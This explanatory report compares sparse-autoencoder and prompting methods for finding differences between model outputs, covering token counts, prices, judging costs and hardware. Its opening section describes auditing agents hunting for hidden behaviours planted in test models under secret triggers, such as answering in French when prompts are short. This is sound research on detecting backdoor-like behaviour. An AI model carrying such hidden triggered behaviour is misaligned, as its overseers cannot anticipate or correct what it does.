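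To test the agents, the team took two otherwise identical models and gave one a hidden instruction whenever a language model judged that the prompt met a trigger condition. The three instructed behaviours were replying in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British spelling. The seven triggers included prompts that were under 30 words, mentioned an animal or contained spelling mistakes. An agent earned half a point for identifying the exact behaviour and half a point for the exact trigger, or a quarter point for a narrower version of either.

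The agents often solved these puzzles at least partly, and were better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. One correctly reported that a model avoids the letter "e" when the prompt contains quotation marks, although only 6 of the 50 starting prompts contained any. Another reported that a model answers English prompts in French when they are shorter than about 175 characters, which received full marks because it was close enough to the actual cutoff of 30 words.

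The team also tried subtler changes, such as making replies about 10% longer or changing the indentation of Python code from four spaces to two. Agents that compared two models almost always did better than agents that examined only one. The indentation change applied only to prompts that mentioned an animal. An agent with both models noticed the new spacing but missed its connection to animals. An agent with one model instead reported that the model named all its fictional cats and dogs Barnaby. That may well be true, but without a second model the agent couldn't tell which of the model's habits were new.

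An agent that chooses its own prompts can still miss the most important difference. The agents didn't find that the Gemma model responds as if its user is a woman, although asking it what to wear to a wedding could have revealed this. They reported more conspicuous side effects of its training instead. They also don't measure how common a behaviour is in ordinary use, so a finding about brave lighthouse keepers could apply to only one conversation in a million.

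This approach works only when researchers can generate new text. An agent can't get another speech on abortion from a senator in 1999, more reviews from last year's customers, or more examples from a training dataset that somebody has already collected. For these corpora, researchers have to find a rare difference in the existing documents, which may contain too few examples to establish it.

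## What does each method cost?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that prompting uses two to eight times as many tokens as an SAE. The table gives their token counts in millions, summed over all the models involved, and the ratios between those counts.

| Comparison | SAE | LLM-S | LLM-C | LLM-S ÷ SAE | LLM-C ÷ SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 and Vicuna | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
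| System prompts | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The large reductions in token count all come from the first row, which compares each of three target models with the other nine models. With only two corpora, the SAE roughly halves the token count.

### Why the number of comparisons matters

The reader model processes each corpus once, and ordinary code can then compare the stored latents in any combination. LLM-S and LLM-C show Gemini the texts again for every comparison. Suppose that there are K corpora of T tokens each, and that an analyst makes m comparisons, each involving c corpora. The two costs are then roughly

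SAE = KT + mR

prompting = m(cT + D)

R is the number of tokens used to relabel the top latents and merge them into hypotheses. D is the number of tokens that prompting uses for everything except reading the replies, mainly the instructions, the list of differences for each prompt, and the steps that shorten this list. In the published counts, R is about 0.4 million tokens per comparison. D is about 1 million for LLM-C with 1,000 pairs of replies.

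The next table applies these values to corpora of 1,000 replies with 500 tokens each, so T is 0.5 million.

| Task | Comparisons | SAE | Prompting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corpora | 1 | 1.4M | 2M | 1.4 |
| Ten corpora, one target against nine | 1 | 5.4M | 6M | 1.1 |
| Ten corpora, each as target in turn | 10 | 9M | 60M | 6.7 |
| Ten corpora, every pair | 45 | 23M | 90M | 3.9 |

The SAE saves tokens when the same texts are used in many comparisons, not simply when there are many corpora. For example, a developer who adds an eleventh chatbot only has to run the new chatbot's replies through the reader model.

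In a single comparison, the SAE's advantage depends on the number of prompts. D grows with that number because Gemini writes a list for each prompt, while R stays about the same because the analyst relabels at most 200 latents. With replies as short as LLaVA's, the two methods would use the same number of tokens at about 375 prompts, and LLM-C would use fewer below that.

Prompting could avoid much of the rereading if Gemini read all ten replies to a prompt together and listed what is distinctive about each. In the example with ten targets, that would take about 15 million tokens instead of 60 million. The SAE uses 9 million. Nobody seems to have tested whether Gemini would describe ten replies at once as carefully as it describes one.

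#### A problem with the largest ratio

The published token counts for the frontier models are hard to reconcile. Llama processed 2.4 million tokens, which is 240 per reply if it read 1,000 replies from each of ten models. That is short for a chatbot, since even a small Qwen model averaged 496 in the study by Kempf and colleagues. At 240 tokens per reply, the formula predicts about 10 million tokens for LLM-C's three comparisons, far below the 27.5 million reported.

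Assuming 800 tokens per reply gives a prediction of 27 million tokens. That length would also explain the Llama count if the count covered only the three target models' replies. In that case, reading all ten corpora would take about 8 million tokens and the SAE's total would be about 9 million, so the saving would be about threefold instead of seven- or eightfold. Alternatively, Gemini may have used many extra tokens to reason about nine rivals at once, which would leave the published ratio intact. This problem doesn't affect the two smaller ratios.

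### Prices in late 2026

Token counts alone don't determine cost, because prices differ between Llama and Gemini and between input and output tokens. In October 2026, Google charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These prices apply here because Jiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), requests for that model have gone to Flash-Lite, at Flash-Lite's rates, since 1 December. A price guide, *Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), listed the same rates for the older model in September.

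Output costs about eight times as much as input, which makes prompting more expensive because Gemini generates a list of differences for every prompt. With the SAE method, the reader model, Llama, generates no text. The SAE uses layer 50 of Llama's 80 layers, so suitable software could stop processing the text there.

Jiang and colleagues don't separate input tokens from output tokens, so any cost is an estimate. For LLM-C, the number of tokens in the embedded descriptions is a minimum for Gemini's output. For the SAE method, we assume that a tenth of the Gemini tokens are output, because Gemini reads long examples and writes short labels. The table's last column gives the price per million Llama tokens at which the two methods would cost the same, ignoring the small cost of embeddings.

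| Comparison | LLM-C, Gemini bill | SAE, Gemini bill | Break-even price for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | $10.53 | $0.57 | $4.15 |
| LLaVA-1.6 and Vicuna | $0.96 | $0.19 | $2.27 |
| System prompts | $6.27 | $0.57 | $0.90 |

If Llama really had to read 8 million tokens for the frontier models, the first break-even price would fall to about $1.24. All three break-even prices would halve if the analyst used Google's batch service, which costs half as much.

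An analyst who runs the SAE on rented hardware pays by the hour, so the price per token depends on how fully they use the hardware. For LLaVA and Vicuna, the SAE saves 77 cents in Gemini charges. Renting enough hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model for even an hour would probably cost more than that. The SAE is more likely to save money on a large job, or for someone who already has the hardware.

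A more expensive Gemini model would also change the result. Releasebot lists Gemini 4 Carbon's standard price since 1 December 2026 as $4 for input and $20 for output. At those rates, LLM-C's bill for the frontier models would be about $124, compared with $6 for the SAE method's Gemini steps. The reader model's cost would stay the same, so the SAE saves more money when the alternative is having a top model read everything.

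### The cost of judging

The published counts cover only generating hypotheses, and checking them can take far more computation. Jiang and colleagues use a separate call, with written reasoning, to check each hypothesis against each reply. Checking ten hypotheses on 1,000 replies from each of ten models, one target and nine rivals, takes 100,000 calls.

If each call takes 600 input tokens and 100 output tokens, judging one target's hypotheses takes 70 million tokens and costs about $43 at Flash-Lite's prices. Judging three targets' hypotheses takes 210 million tokens. Adding this to both methods gives about 214 million tokens for the SAE and 238 million for LLM-C, so LLM-C uses 11% more tokens with judging included, compared with nearly eight times as many without it.

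This cost is easy to reduce. Kempf and colleagues give their judge up to ten hypotheses per call and ask only for verdicts. Doing the same here would cut the 100,000 calls to 10,000 and the bill to about $5 per target, although a judge that doesn't explain its reasoning may make more mistakes. Output tokens account for $25 of the $43 in the example, and in November 2026 Google released Gemini Decision 1, which Releasebot describes as making yes-or-no decisions with no output tokens.

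An analyst can also judge only a sample of each corpus. If each sample has 200 replies and about 10% of them have the property, the standard error of the difference between the two corpora is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a 20-point difference but not a 2-point one.

### Training and labelling the SAE

Jiang and colleagues also didn't have to train the SAE or label its latents, because Goodfire had done both. Training takes a lot of compute because the reader model first has to process a large amount of text. The reference SAEs in the study by Ghosh and colleagues used 500 million tokens, about 200 times as many as Llama processed for the frontier models. An analyst who uses a public SAE doesn't have to train one, but someone whose texts need a specialised dictionary may have to.

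Labelling is cheaper. In the LLaVA comparison, labelling 200 latents took 0.36 million tokens. At that rate, labelling all 61,521 would take about 110 million tokens and cost roughly $60 at Flash-Lite's prices. Code can rank unlabelled latents and a language model can then describe the top 200, so comparing corpora doesn't strictly require labelling them all. A full set of labels is mainly useful for searching the dictionary.

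### One prompt for both corpora

The cheapest method is to put both corpora into one prompt and ask for the differences. This processes each text only once and needs no relabelling, clustering or reader model. The LLaVA and Vicuna replies contain about 340,000 tokens, which fit in the 1,048,576-token context window listed in Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. The input would cost about 10 cents with that model and use half as many tokens as the SAE method. Gemini 4 Neon, a much stronger model, could process the same texts for about a dollar, at the $3 per million tokens that Releasebot gives.

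When one difference dominates, a single prompt can do about as well as an SAE, but the answer may depend on the order of the texts. Ten runs with the texts reshuffled would take 3.4 million tokens and cost only about a dollar with Flash-Lite. If the analyst keeps the order fixed and asks several questions about the same texts, Google charges a tenth of the normal input price for the stored part of the prompt, plus a storage fee.

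Putting the corpora in a single prompt stops working when they outgrow the context window. Each system-prompt comparison involves about 4.2 million tokens of replies, and one prompt could hold at most a quarter of them. A random sample is enough to find common differences but leaves out most examples of rare ones. An SAE can handle corpora of any size because it processes one document at a time.

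### Hardware and available SAEs

The reader model must have open weights, because an SAE needs the model's internal activations and companies don't provide these for models such as Gemini 4. Prompting requires only an account with a provider, although the version by Kempf and colleagues also computes embeddings with an open 8-billion-parameter model, which needs hardware or a host.

The 2,048-token limit in Jiang and colleagues' experiments came from Goodfire's API, which ran the SAE for them. Goodfire deprecated this API in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The SAE is still public, and Jiang and colleagues' toolkit, *InterpEmbed*, runs it on the analyst's hardware. The toolkit saves the latents' values, so later comparisons don't have to repeat this compute-intensive step. Running the SAE locally also removes the API's length limit,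 but an SAE trained on chat conversations may be less reliable on much longer documents.

Memory is the main obstacle. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes for its weights, more than most single graphics processors have. The SAE adds about two gigabytes. InterpEmbed can store the weights at lower precision to save memory, but this could change whether a latent close to its threshold fires.

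The website Neuronpedia runs Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE for users who lack the hardware. When the service launched, it accepted four texts per request, each up to 256 tokens long. Under those limits, an analyst with 10,000 replies of 500 tokens would have to split each reply in two and send 5,000 requests. The reader model would then process the second half of each reply without the first.

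Smaller reader models are much easier to run. The table lists some that have public SAEs, with the approximate memory needed for the model's weights alone.

| Reader model | Latents in a public SAE | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65,536 | 140 GB |
| Gemma 2 27B | about 131,000 | 54 GB |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 16,000 or 131,000 | 18 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65,536 | 16 GB |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 16,000 or 65,000 | 5 GB |

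Neuronpedia also has SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and *Llama Scope* (2024) provides another set for Llama 3.1 8B. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the 8B Llama should cost about a ninth as much to run as the 70B.

The smaller Llama is the most obvious substitute because Goodfire trained both SAEs on the same kind of data. But its labels were less accurate on chatbot replies, and Goodfire reports removing about 30% of its latents, compared with 3.5% for the 70B. These figures include latents that never fired and latents related to harmful content. Gemma 2 2B costs even less to run, but it was notably worse at recovering known differences. Gemma 2 9B with the larger dictionary may be a good compromise, since dictionary size mattered more than model size in the search experiments. However, Jiang and colleagues didn't test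 it on comparing corpora.

Software for running reader models is also getting faster. In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) presents interp-engine, an open-source program that Neuronpedia uses to extract activations. Lin reports that it runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model, with more than 40 times the throughput of the widely used Transformers library. It also recommends hardware for a given model. A similar gain on Llama would greatly reduce the reader model's share of the cost, but the analyst would still have to set up the model, whereas a single prompt takes a few minutes to write.
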